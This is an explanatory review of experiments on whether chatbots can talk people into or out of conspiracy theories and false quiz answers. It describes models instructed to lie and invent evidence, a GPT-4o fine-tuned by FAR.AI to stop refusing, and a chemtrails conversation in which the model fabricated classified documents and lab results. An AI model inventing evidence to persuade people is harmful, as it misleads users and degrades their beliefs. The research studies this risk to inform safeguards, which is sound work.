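# Can language models persuade people to believe falsehoods and conspiracy theories?

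## Why might a false claim be harder to argue for than a true one?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe in a short conversation. Psychologists have measured the effect on support for presidential candidates, on doubts about climate change and vaccines and, since 2024, on belief in conspiracy theories. The first conspiracy experiments had a model argue believers out of their theory, which researchers call debunking. Later ones had the model argue that the theory was true, which they call bunking. Comparing the two is a way to test the old hope that the truth has an advantage in an argument.

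Researchers define "conspiracy theory" without assuming that the theory is false, although the phrase implies this in everyday speech. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a theory that two or more actors have coordinated in secret to achieve an outcome, where the matter is of public interest but not public knowledge. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) also requires the plotters to be powerful and the events significant. Some theories that met the definition until documents came out have turned out to be true. The CIA ran MK Ultra, a covert programme of mind-control experiments, American military planners drew up Operation Northwoods, a 1962 proposal to stage attacks and blame Cuba, and the tobacco industry hid what it knew about smoking.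 As a class, though, conspiracy theories are false more often than other beliefs, so Costello and colleagues use them as a stand-in for claims that many people believe despite poor evidence. By some past estimates, as many as half of Americans believe at least one conspiracy theory.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of work on persuasion by AI, describes a large language model as a program that learns from hundreds of billions of words or more to predict patterns in how people use language. That text includes a great deal that people wrote to persuade one another, including arguments by conspiracy theorists and their critics. Whoever deploys the model can give it standing instructions before the user writes anything. These instructions are called the system prompt, and users normally don't see them. In a persuasion experiment,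 the system prompt tells the model which side to argue, and often what the participant believes and why. Guardrails are the training and filters a developer uses to try to make a model decline harmful requests. A request for help building a weapon is easy to classify as harmful, but a request to argue that NASA faked the Moon landings is harder to classify because a novelist or a debating coach might also make it.

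### The 2024 debunking study

Psychologists used to have little hope of arguing anyone out of a conspiracy theory. According to the leading theories, people hold such beliefs because they meet a need for certainty, control or a feeling of being unusual, and evidence doesn't remove that need. The results of earlier attempts fitted this view. About half of the interventions examined in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (2023), a systematic review, were priming tasks, which try to put people into an analytical or sceptical frame of mind. Most of these reduced belief, but generally only slightly.

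In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too generic. A committed believer often knows more about the theory than the person trying to refute it, and two people may believe the same theory because of different evidence. A language model can draw on more material than any one debunker and can answer the specific points a believer raises.

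To test this, the researchers asked participants to describe, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, summarized the description in one sentence, and the participant rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers call this theory the focal conspiracy. Participants then had a three-round conversation, lasting 8.4 minutes on average, with the model, which was instructed to persuade them that the theory was wrong. A control group talked with the same model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats are better than dogs. Everyone then rated the sentence again.

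Over two experiments with 2,190 believers, confidence in the conspiracy theory under discussion fell by about 20 per cent. In the first experiment, the fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group, and 27.4 per cent of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, against 2.4 per cent of the controls. In the second, the gap was 12.3 points. When the researchers followed up with the first group after ten days and again after two months, belief had not risen again. Most participants still leaned towards their theory after the conversation, and the sample consisted of Americans who take surveys for pay, so the study provides no evidence about dedicated activists. The effect was still much larger than researchers in the field had come to expect. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot uses AI to make belief in conspiracy theories crumble* (2026) reports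 that the American Association for the Advancement of Science chose the paper for its top honours.

Later work has repeated the result, usually with smaller effects. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of the debunking conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an expert and others that they were talking to an AI. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points whichever label people saw, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has applied the method to antisemitic conspiracy theories. Several of these studies share authors with the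 original, so the one by Ballot and colleagues, at Radboud University and the University of Erfurt, is a more useful check. They also found that debunking reduced belief, in their case in COVID-19 theories. Belief fell by 7 points among people who knew they were debating a chatbot and rose by less than one point among the controls. It fell almost twice as far among people who thought their opponent was human, a difference Boissin and colleagues did not find.

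If models persuade mainly by presenting evidence, they should be less persuasive when there is little evidence to present. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports debunking experiments run within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. In both cases, belief fell by about 7 points relative to a control conversation, roughly half the effect in the 2024 study. A static list of the known facts reduced belief less than the conversation did. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was public about the gunman's motives, the model relied less on facts and logic than in conversations about older theories and more on advice to wait until more was known. Debunking therefore still worked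 when few facts were available. It may have been less effective, but the comparison with the 2024 study is loose because the samples and topics differ.

None of these experiments could show what would happen if the model argued for something false. In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of the model's claims true and one misleading, so the model was using accurate material to argue for conclusions that were mostly correct. In 1.2 per cent of cases, the participant had named a theory that is unambiguously true, such as MK Ultra, and the model's arguments produced no detectable drop in belief. This hints at a limit on the model's persuasiveness, but it involves only some two dozen people, and the confidence interval on the effect runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. Costello, Pennycook and Rand listed the comparison between true and false content as a key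 open question. They also noted that lies might make for more compelling arguments, in which case a model with loose guardrails could out-persuade a carefully restricted one.

### Two expectations

Someone arguing for a true claim can point to evidence that already exists, including observations that nobody collected with the argument in mind. Jones and Bergen add that true explanations are consistent with themselves, whereas someone defending a falsehood will sooner or later have to hide a contradiction or explain it away. People are also less gullible than most of us assume. As Costello and colleagues summarise the psychology, strong arguments move people more than weak ones, which may be one reason mass persuasion so often fails. Some psychologists go further and hold that human reasoning evolved to scrutinise claims that might mislead us. Together, these points suggest that once language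 models let anyone produce arguments with almost no effort, persuasion will depend on the quality of the arguments, and the side with better evidence will gain.

Jones and Bergen extend the thought from one listener to a whole population by way of jury theorems, results in probability about majority votes. Suppose each person judges a claim correctly with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability

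0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

and a majority of 101 is right about 98 per cent of the time. The optimism depends on both assumptions. If an argument pushes each person's chance of being right below one half, the same arithmetic makes larger groups worse, and if one chatbot has talked to everybody their errors are no longer independent.

A false claim might instead be easier to argue for, because the persuader can invent whatever leaked memo or eyewitness the listener would find convincing. An honest persuader has to work with the evidence that exists, which may be dull, technical or incomplete. Jones and Bergen compare the possible outcome to supernormal stimuli such as refined sugar, which trigger an evolved craving more strongly than anything in nature but give none of the original benefit. A search through enough arguments might turn up "supernormal arguments", which satisfy people's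 sense of plausibility without staying close to the truth. Their example is young-earth creationism, which may persist because it is more intuitive than natural selection and offers a sense of purpose.

Costello and colleagues distinguish two forms of the expectation that false claims are no harder to argue for than true ones. In the milder form, a model persuades by presenting many statements that look like facts, whether or not they are, so it does about equally well on either side. In the stronger form, false claims are more persuasive because nothing constrains what the model can say for them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) offers some early support for the idea that persuasiveness and accuracy can diverge. The instruction that made models most persuasive also lowered the share of accurate claims among the strongest models. The stronger form, however,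 assumes that a model arguing for the truth won't invent evidence. If its instructions allow it to, both sides have the same freedom.

A model that is allowed to lie can invent a document as easily as it can cite a real one, so true claims lose the advantage of having more evidence available. Any advantage they still have must come from listeners noticing that something is wrong. Listeners might catch a contradiction, recall a fact that doesn't fit, or find the story too strange. But in a few minutes of chat about an unfamiliar subject, they have little information to judge by.

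The evidence Jones and Bergen gathered in 2024 suggests that true claims are easier to argue for, but it is not conclusive. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, two models debated the answer to a question about a short story that the human judges had not read. Judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after reading the debate, against 60 per cent without it. In a similar experiment with human debaters, by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. But Khan's debaters could produce verified quotations from the story, and Jones and Bergen point out that this gave the truth an advantage it may lack in ordinary conversation. Khan and colleagues also tested a single adviser with no opponent, which is much closer to how people use a chatbot. In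 that version, more capable models led judges into more mistakes when they argued for a false answer.

Jones and Bergen suggest that if valid arguments are more persuasive than invalid ones, more persuasive machines could raise the standard of public debate and bring people closer to agreement. Otherwise, they say, people might change their minds more often and for worse reasons, or learn to distrust every clever argument, including the good ones.

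It is hard to test whether false claims are harder to argue for, because people dispute many of the claims that matter most and experts have changed their minds about others. One solution is to use questions with known answers. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and preregistered the prediction that a model would do better when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. In their review, Jones and Bergen proposed a solution that doesn't require known answers, which is to test whether a model can move people both towards and away from the same claim. If it can, its persuasive power does not depend on whether the claim is true.

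In the bunking experiments, which follow this second plan, a model talks to people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory and argues for or against it. The experiments test whether a model that is allowed to make things up can increase belief in the theory and, if so, whether it shifts belief as much as when it argues against the theory.

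## How do researchers test whether a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory?

The bunking experiments follow the pattern of the 2024 debunking study, in which people rated a conspiracy theory before and after a chat with a model. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) described three such experiments. The revised paper, which the previous section introduced under its new title, added a fourth. It covers 3,996 Americans who took a survey online.

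The researchers recruited through the Cint Exchange, a marketplace where survey panels sell access to their members. They admitted only people using a desktop or laptop computer and set quotas for equal numbers of women and men. After giving consent, participants said how much they trusted AI technologies such as ChatGPT. They also filled in the Generic Conspiracist Beliefs Scale, 15 questions that measure how readily someone believes in conspiracies in general. They answered both again after the chat so the researchers could see whether an argument about one theory changed people's attitudes to other theories or to AI.

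Participants then read a short explanation of conspiracy theories, with examples, and described in a sentence or two one they were unsure about. They also gave their reasons, including the evidence that made them believe it and whatever made them doubt it. A language model classified the answers as real uncertainty, firm belief or disbelief, or unusable text, such as nonsense or answers that looked machine-written. Participants whose answers failed this check could try once more, and the researchers dropped those who failed again.

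This filter was lenient because the researchers told the model to accept doubtful cases and to use the everyday idea of a conspiracy theory, which could include sightings of unknown creatures and paranormal events. Some participants may therefore have discussed theories that involve no conspirators. But most of the topics that many people discussed were familiar. In Study 1, 178 people discussed the assassination of John F. Kennedy, 101 discussed COVID-19, 56 discussed the manipulation of American elections and 43 discussed the attacks of 11 September 2001.

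As in the 2024 study, an AI tool then summarised the description as a single statement, and participants rated how strongly they believed it from 0 to 100, with 50 marked "uncertain". The researchers analysed only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, a rule they had fixed before collecting the data. They randomly assigned half of these people to bunking and half to debunking.

The system prompt described the conversation as research on persuasion. It instructed the model to address the participant's own theory, to be as persuasive as it could while staying on topic, and not to return to neutral explanation. In the first two studies, it also allowed the model to lie and invent evidence, whichever side it was arguing. The chat ended after the participant sent ten messages, or earlier if they clicked a button that appeared after two. Participants then rated the conspiracy theory again,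 along with how strong the model's arguments were, how much new information they had learned, and how biased and collaborative the model had seemed.

People in the debunking group had no further conversation, but those in the bunking group went on to the corrective debrief. They read that the AI might have given them false or misleading information, and had to answer questions showing that they understood this. They then chatted with a second AI assistant, which had the full text of the first conversation, including the persuader's instructions, and was tasked with correcting every false claim in detail. Afterwards they rated the focal conspiracy a third time. The whole survey took 26 minutes on average in Study 1 and 22 minutes in Studies 2 and 3.

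### The chemtrails conversation

To show how this works, Costello and colleagues published one participant's conversation. The participant was unsure whether the government spreads chemtrails to control people's behaviour, and gave a first rating of 49, almost exactly "uncertain". Believers in chemtrails think that the white lines behind aircraft, which are mostly ice crystals, contain chemicals that somebody is secretly spraying.

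The model endorsed the theory in its first reply. It described government programmes to spray aerosols, mentioned classified documents, and wrote that independent laboratories had found barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. The participant remarked that the spraying seemed to affect more than behaviour. The model then wrote that it damaged health and ecosystems and that nobody had consented to it, and expressed sympathy with the participant's alarm. By the end, the participant wrote that people had to stand up to those in power and make it stop. The second rating was 99. It fell to 10 after the corrective debrief, well below the first rating.

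The researchers first reported that this conversation came from Study 1, which used a model with most of its guardrails removed. In the revised paper, they say it came from Study 2, which used the ordinary GPT-4o that OpenAI sold to the public. If the revision is right, OpenAI's safety training did not stop the model from inventing a secret spraying programme for someone who had only said they weren't sure.

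This case illustrates the procedure but isn't a typical result. The person's rating rose 50 points, from 49 to 99, one point short of the maximum. In Study 1, fewer than one in ten people in the bunking group moved by 40 points or more.

### Why the researchers chose people who were unsure

The researchers start with people who are unsure about a theory and randomly assign them to hear the model argue for it ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). They could instead have had the model debunk the theory for believers and bunk it for sceptics, but those groups differ in many psychological respects besides the belief itself. If the sceptics then moved less than the believers, nobody could tell whether bunking is harder than debunking or whether sceptics are harder to persuade.

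The 0–100 scale is another reason to study people who are unsure. A believer at 95 can rise only five points but fall 95, so comparing rises with falls would favour debunking. Someone near 50 has about equal room in each direction.

These experiments provide no evidence about committed believers or firm sceptics. Debunking experiments provide some evidence about believers. The 2024 study by Costello and colleagues found that debunking worked even on people with deeply entrenched beliefs. In *Just the facts*, participants began with an average rating of about 82. Among those who called their theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, ratings still fell by 8 points on average when the model used evidence.

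There is no matching evidence for firm sceptics, who matter more for whether a chatbot can talk people into a conspiracy theory. Someone who rates the chemtrails theory at 3 may have good reasons for rejecting it or may simply find it absurd, and either could protect them. Of two people who rate it near 50, one may have read a lot and found the evidence balanced, while the other may never have thought about it and is probably easier to persuade in either direction. The results therefore measure how far a model can move undecided people, and they may overstate how far it could move the public as a whole.

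### The four studies

The first three studies used the same procedure but differed in the model or instructions. The sample sizes below are from the first version of the paper, after exclusions.

| Study | Model | Instruction about accuracy | People analysed | Preregistered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o, jailbreak-tuned | May lie and invent evidence | 1,092 | Yes |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | May lie and invent evidence | 814 | Yes |
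| 3 | Standard GPT-4o | Must use only accurate arguments | 818 | Not separately |

FAR.AI, an AI safety research institute where several of the paper's authors work, made the jailbreak-tuned model by training GPT-4o further until it almost never refused a request. Comparing Studies 1 and 2 therefore tests whether OpenAI's guardrails make a difference. Study 3 adds the truth constraint to both sides, so the model in the bunking group still had to argue for the theory, but only with true statements.

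The revision added Study 4. The first three samples total 2,724 people, so if they did not change, the fourth has about 1,270. The revised paper also uses mock social media posts to examine whether people pass on their new beliefs.

Researchers preregister a study by filing their plan, including the main analyses, before they collect the data. This stops them from trying many analyses and reporting the one with the most striking result. In the first version of their paper, Costello and colleagues described all three experiments as preregistered but gave only two registration numbers. Study 3 had no registration of its own, although it is the source of the revised title's claim that AI promotes conspiracy theories effectively "unless it is truth constrained". The flaw is minor, since the researchers kept the design of the two registered studies and changed only the instructions, which left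 them little freedom to choose a convenient analysis. They had more freedom in explaining why the truth constraint weakened bunking, and they describe their analysis of how often the model refused to argue for the theory as post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the data.

### Objections to the design

**No group without persuasion.** Every participant in the first three studies talked to a model that was trying to change their mind. Ratings can drift even when nobody argues, because people who answer the same question twice don't always give the same answer. Suppose that bunking raises belief by B points, that debunking lowers it by D, and that simply rating a statement twice lowers it by d. The researchers would then observe

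a rise of B − d in the bunking group and a fall of D + d in the debunking group.

The two measured changes are B − d and D + d, where d is the drift. They add up to B + D, so drift does not affect the gap that opens between the groups. Subtracting the second from the first gives (B − D) − 2d, so drift counts twice in the comparison researchers need to tell whether true or false claims are more persuasive.

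Costello and colleagues rely on random assignment, and their main measure is the comparison between the two groups. Their best evidence that the drift is small comes from another paper, *Just the facts*. In its second experiment, 203 believers had a control conversation on an unrelated topic, as in the 2024 study. Their belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points among those whose theory the model argued against. If undecided people drifted by the same amount, the comparison between the sizes of the bunking and debunking effects would be off by 2.8 points. That is small compared with effects of more than ten points in each direction, but a gap of two or three points between the two effects would be very weak evidence of a real difference.

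The believers in that experiment started near the top of the scale, where ratings have more room to fall than to rise, so undecided people's ratings may well drift less. But a chat about an unrelated topic doesn't measure the effect of discussing the theory neutrally. Spending ten minutes on chemtrails might make the idea seem more serious, whichever side the model takes.

**Participants guessing what the researchers want.** People in experiments sometimes give the answer they think the researchers hope for, which psychologists call a demand effect. That answer is fairly easy to guess after a model has argued hard for one side. This objection is serious because the studies' central result, that bunking and debunking appear equally effective, could arise without any change in belief if participants politely moved the slider in whichever direction the model had pushed.

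In the revision, Costello and colleagues cite work on this problem by the political scientists Mummolo and Peterson, who found that telling people the purpose of a survey experiment made little difference to their answers. *Just the facts* contains a more direct test, in which the researchers told some participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief fell by 9.1 points in this group and by 10.9 points among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the experiment could not have detected a difference smaller than about six or seven points, and it covered only debunking. The warning might also have made some people resist and others go along, and these reactions could have cancelled out.

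Participants in Study 3 could also guess the model's aim, yet bunking worked much less well when the model had to be accurate. If people were only being polite, the quality of the evidence shouldn't have mattered so much. But a model that can't invent evidence may also argue less insistently, which would make its aim less obvious.

This objection applies most to the third rating. By then, the researchers have told participants that the AI may have misled them, checked that they understood, and given them a second AI meant to correct the first. Someone who still believed in chemtrails might hesitate to say so.

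**The wording of the rated statement.** Participants rated their belief in an AI-written summary just after writing down their reasons. Writing those reasons might have changed the first rating. The summary might also have included the participant's own evidence, so a lower rating could mean only that they had given up one detail. *Just the facts* tested both possibilities with believers. Belief fell by 10.3 points when participants gave their first rating before their evidence, and by 13.3 points when the summary left their evidence out. Neither drop differed reliably from the one under the standard procedure.

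Participants in Studies 1 and 2 were about 59 on average, considerably older than the average American adult. In the first three studies, 82 to 88 per cent of participants were white. Many older people have less experience with chatbots, and might find them either more impressive or less believable than younger people do. People who take surveys for money may also pay little attention, and some use AI to write their answers, which the screening model could catch only when it was obvious.

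Costello and colleagues' samples covered a range of political views, with an average near the middle of a scale from liberal to conservative. Political views were related to the size of the effect in Study 1 but not in Studies 2 or 3. Participants in *Just the facts* came from a different survey company and were on average 36 years old in one experiment and 41 in the other. Debunking still reduced their belief about as much as it did in the bunking studies, and age made no detectable difference in the second experiment. This supports the debunking half of the comparison, but it doesn't rule out that older people are easier to talk into a theory.

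The researchers deliberately tried to strengthen beliefs that were probably false, including some about vaccines or elections, where a false belief can do harm. MIT's ethics committee classed the research as exempt from full review, and the researchers report that a review board at either MIT or Cornell approved each study. Their main safeguard was the corrective debrief in the same session, which on average left people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

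The safeguard had gaps. Anyone who closed their browser halfway through could have missed the correction. The debunking group had no corrective chat, although the model arguing with them in Studies 1 and 2 was also allowed to invent evidence. In Study 1, an automated fact-checker rated about one in ten of the model's debunking claims as largely inaccurate. Some of these participants may have left with a more accurate opinion of the conspiracy theory and a few false beliefs that supported that opinion.

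Correcting everyone also means the researchers can't learn how long a belief induced by a chatbot would last if nobody challenged it. To find out, they would have to leave people misled for weeks. The 2024 debunking study could follow people for two months because its chatbot was trying to correct false beliefs.

The paper by Costello and colleagues is still a preprint, released without waiting for a journal's peer review. FAR.AI lists it only as a preprint, and no outside group appears to have published a critique of it. The researchers have put the conversations online in a searchable browser, along with their code and processed data, so others can check the work.

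## Can models also persuade people of false claims that are not conspiracy theories?

In the first two bunking studies, where the model was free to invent evidence, it was about as good at talking undecided people into a conspiracy theory as out of one. On the 100-point scale, average belief rose by 13.6 points in Study 1 and 11.9 in Study 2 when the model argued for the theory, and fell by 12.1 and 12.9 points when it argued against. Conspiracy theories may be unusual, though, because believers can explain away missing evidence as part of the cover-up. Other researchers have made similar comparisons where the right answer is known, using quiz questions, physics puzzles, news headlines and people's memory of an article they had just read.

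### A quiz with money at stake

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 Americans for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of these, 354 acted as persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, 354 discussed each question in a short online chat with a human persuader, and 354 did so with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic.

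A third of the questions were true-or-false trivia, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia. Another third paired the right answer with an invented one, such as whether the first person on the Moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. The rest asked for forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI, and that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

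The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful persuaders earned a bonus of £10, twice the basic fee. Without a bonus, quiz takers may be easier to persuade and human persuaders may not work very hard, which would make the model look more persuasive than it is. Claude's system prompt described the task as a role-playing game to which the partner had consented, and allowed Claude to lie.

In a follow-up with 559 new participants, the researchers replaced Claude with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, and the forecasts with six statements about personal finance and twelve about conspiracies. Half of the conspiracy statements were true (e.g. the CIA tested LSD on unwitting citizens) and half were false (e.g. a film studio staged the Moon landings).

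| Persuader | Right answers with no persuader | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (up 12.2 points) | 55.1% (down 15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (up 7.8) | 62.4% (down 7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (up 8.3) | 57.8% (down 17.5) |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, whether it argued for the right answer or the wrong one. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study on the trivia and invented-answer questions that both studies used. DeepSeek did better than the humans only when it argued for the wrong answer. Its results in the table include the conspiracy statements, but these made up only 12 of the 54 questions, so the totals are weak evidence about conspiracy theories in particular.

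### Why the gap in compliance is not a truth advantage

Liu and colleagues also report compliance, which in this study means how often quiz takers gave the answer the persuader argued for. With Claude as the persuader, compliance was 88.6 per cent for right answers and 45.7 per cent for wrong ones, a gap of 43 points. About 40 of those points would have appeared without any persuasion, because people who took the quiz alone chose the right answer 70.2 per cent of the time and the wrong one 29.8 per cent of the time.

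Comparing accuracy with the people who had no persuader removes this problem but leaves unequal room to move, which Costello and colleagues avoided by studying undecided people. If 70.2 per cent of answers are already right, the best possible persuader can add only 29.8 points, while the most deceptive one can remove 70.2. Suppose that an argument wins over the same share, p, of the people who would otherwise have disagreed, whether or not it is true. The researchers would then observe

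a rise of 29.8 × p points for true answers and a fall of 70.2 × p points for false ones.

If deception and honest persuasion changed equal shares of the answers they could change, the fall in accuracy would be about 2.4 times the rise. In the experiment it was only 1.2 times the rise. Claude corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong (12.2 out of 29.8) and made wrong about 22 per cent of those that would have been right (15.1 out of 70.2). DeepSeek's figures are 34 and 23 per cent. Deception therefore had the larger effect in percentage points, but honest persuasion changed a larger share of the answers it could change.

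Liu and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that future studies use questions that people get right about half the time. In one check, they dropped 12 questions that more than 90 per cent of people had answered correctly on their own. The gain from Claude's honest persuasion then rose to 15.3 points and the damage from its deception fell to 10.9. With all the questions included, the damage had been larger than the gain.

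The larger share for honest persuasion may reflect what people already knew, so it doesn't show that true arguments are better. People who answer a quiz question correctly often know the answer, while many who get it wrong are guessing. Someone who remembers Neil Armstrong will resist the answer Lassie Armstrong however well the model argues for it. Researchers have to record how sure people were beforehand to separate the quality of the argument from prior knowledge.

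When Claude argued for the "truthful" answer, 88.6 per cent of people followed it, but accuracy was only 82.4 per cent. The figures differ because of the forecasting questions, whose answers nobody knew on the day of the quiz. For these, the researchers gave the persuaders the trend over the previous two weeks and treated an answer that followed it as the "truthful" one. They scored compliance against this trend, but accuracy against what happened two weeks later. The trend held for 14 of the 18 questions, so anyone who took the "truthful" advice on the other four was wrong.

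When the forecasting questions are excluded, people chose the answer Claude argued for 94.0 per cent of the time when it was right and 40.0 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Claude raised accuracy by about 14 points when honest and lowered it by about 19 when deceptive. Both changes imply that people without a persuader got about 80 per cent of the remaining questions right. The forecasts therefore made both effects smaller in the main results, because for a third of the questions "arguing for the truth" meant arguing that a recent trend would continue.

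### Truth had an advantage only with confident people

Jones and colleagues used a quiz that was closer to the ideal. Participants got the 30 questions right about half the time, so their accuracy could rise about as much as it could fall. They also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser that argued for the answer the researchers had assigned it. On the last question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

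In the first two experiments, participants had been very unsure about that last question, with an average confidence of just over 20. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and its system prompt allowed it to give false information. In the first experiment, with 123 students, it persuaded people to switch to a false answer 82 per cent of the time and to a true one 76 per cent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, so the prediction that truth would have an advantage was not supported. The second experiment, with 128 students, found no advantage for truth on the last question either.

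The researchers then combined the 677 conversations from their four experiments in which the model disagreed with the participant and its earlier record could not explain the result. The model succeeded 81 per cent of the time with true answers and 71 per cent with false ones. The researchers estimated that this advantage grew with the participant's confidence, from about 1 percentage point when the participant was 50 per cent confident to about 17 points at 90 per cent.

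Most of this effect came from people who were initially right. The model's estimated chance of talking them out of a correct answer fell from 82 per cent when they were 50 per cent confident to 60 per cent when they were 90 per cent confident. For people who were wrong, the same rise in confidence lowered the chance of correcting them only from 83 to 77 per cent. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, but the pattern is what one would expect if people detect falsehoods by comparing them with what they know.

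Conversation also seems to matter. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line AI hint that named an answer without giving reasons. In the four conversations before the last one, among people who disagreed with the AI and received no feedback, true hints persuaded 25 per cent of the time and false hints 32 per cent. When the model could argue for its answer, the figures were 81 per cent for true answers and 48 per cent for false ones. An explanation gives people more to check than a bare answer does.

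Across all the experiments, models stopped defending their assigned answer in 8 per cent of the conversations in which that answer was false, and in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. The rate was higher for a puzzle about when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. The answer is day nine, because the starter doubles once more on day ten. When the researchers assigned the model to defend day five, it abandoned that answer 54 per cent of the time.

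The cases in which models gave up account for part of the truth advantage. When the researchers removed them from the combined results, the overall advantage shrank to just below statistical significance, although the effect of confidence became stronger. The sourdough puzzle is a poor guide to most false claims because one line of arithmetic refutes its false answer. On 11 of the 30 questions, the models never gave up, and probably no calculation could settle whether somebody is secretly spraying chemicals from aircraft.

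Newer models may also be less likely to concede. Jones and colleagues used GPT-5 for the fourth experiment, and it never conceded in 702 conversations. They had removed some of the hardest positions to defend, but on the remaining questions, GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 per cent of conversations when defending false answers.

#### Human advisers

The fourth experiment also compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using 386 adults, some of whom acted as advisers. The model persuaded people in 83 per cent of all conversations and the humans in 65 per cent. On the last question, which participants now answered with an average confidence of 90, human advisers succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78 per cent of the time when arguing for the truth and 63 per cent when arguing for a falsehood, a gap that narrowly missed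 statistical significance. The gap was about twice as large for human advisers, but the sample was too small to show that humans and the model differ in this respect.

The gap may be larger among humans partly because many people are bad at arguing for something they believe is false. All the advisers had answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned them a side. When they argued against their own answer, they succeeded 74 per cent of the time if the assigned answer was true and only 26 per cent if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the figures were 56 and 43 per cent, which did not differ reliably. If this explanation is right, truth has an advantage in ordinary arguments partly because lying is uncomfortable or takes effort, and people lose that protection when the persuader is a model that will defend any position.

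GPT-5's small advantage when arguing for the truth might come from arguing for the answer it would give by default, because it usually answers these puzzles correctly. If a developer trained a model to give a false answer by default, that answer might benefit instead. The human results are somewhat reassuring, because people who had first got a question wrong were just as successful when arguing for the truth as people who had got it right.

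#### What this implies for the conspiracy studies

The dependence on confidence helps explain why the conspiracy studies found so little difference between bunking and debunking. Those studies included only undecided people, with ratings from 25 to 75. A rating of 75 is halfway between uncertainty and certainty, or about 50 on the confidence scale used by Jones and colleagues. Everyone in the conspiracy studies was therefore in the range where Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage. This conversion is rough because puzzles and conspiracy theories differ in many ways, but the two sets of results are consistent.

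They also suggest that people who firmly reject a conspiracy theory would be harder to persuade than the undecided, provided that they know something about the subject. Confidence alone is a poor guide to whether they do. In the puzzle experiments, participants were at least 90 per cent confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong.

### Can people learn that an adviser is wrong?

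Most persuasion experiments involve one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, but people outside the laboratory consult the same chatbot repeatedly. They might learn to ignore one that keeps misleading them. Jones and colleagues tested this by making the chatbot right on all, half or none of the first four questions.

In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, they accepted the adviser's answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. People had learned something, but the last figure is still remarkable. Someone who is unsure will sometimes switch answers by chance, and the researchers estimated that chance as

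(1 − c) / 2,

where c is the person's confidence as a fraction. Someone with no confidence would switch half the time, and someone with complete confidence never would. For the unsure participants in this experiment, it averaged 40 per cent. An adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still did clearly better than that.

The second experiment left out the correct answers. Participants now accepted the adviser's fifth answer 90, 88 and 89 per cent of the time, so its record made no difference.

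These participants were unsure of their answers and might reasonably have deferred to anyone who sounded informed. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a much harder test of persuasion. The last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see the correct answers or not, which rules out recruitment of different students as the reason the first two experiments differed.

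With feedback, an adviser with a perfect record talked 67 per cent of participants out of their correct answer, and one that had always been wrong talked 21 per cent out of it. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the adviser with the perfect record and 48 per cent for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that could easily be chance. The 48 per cent had been almost certain of the correct answer they gave up. By chance, about 3 per cent would have given it up.

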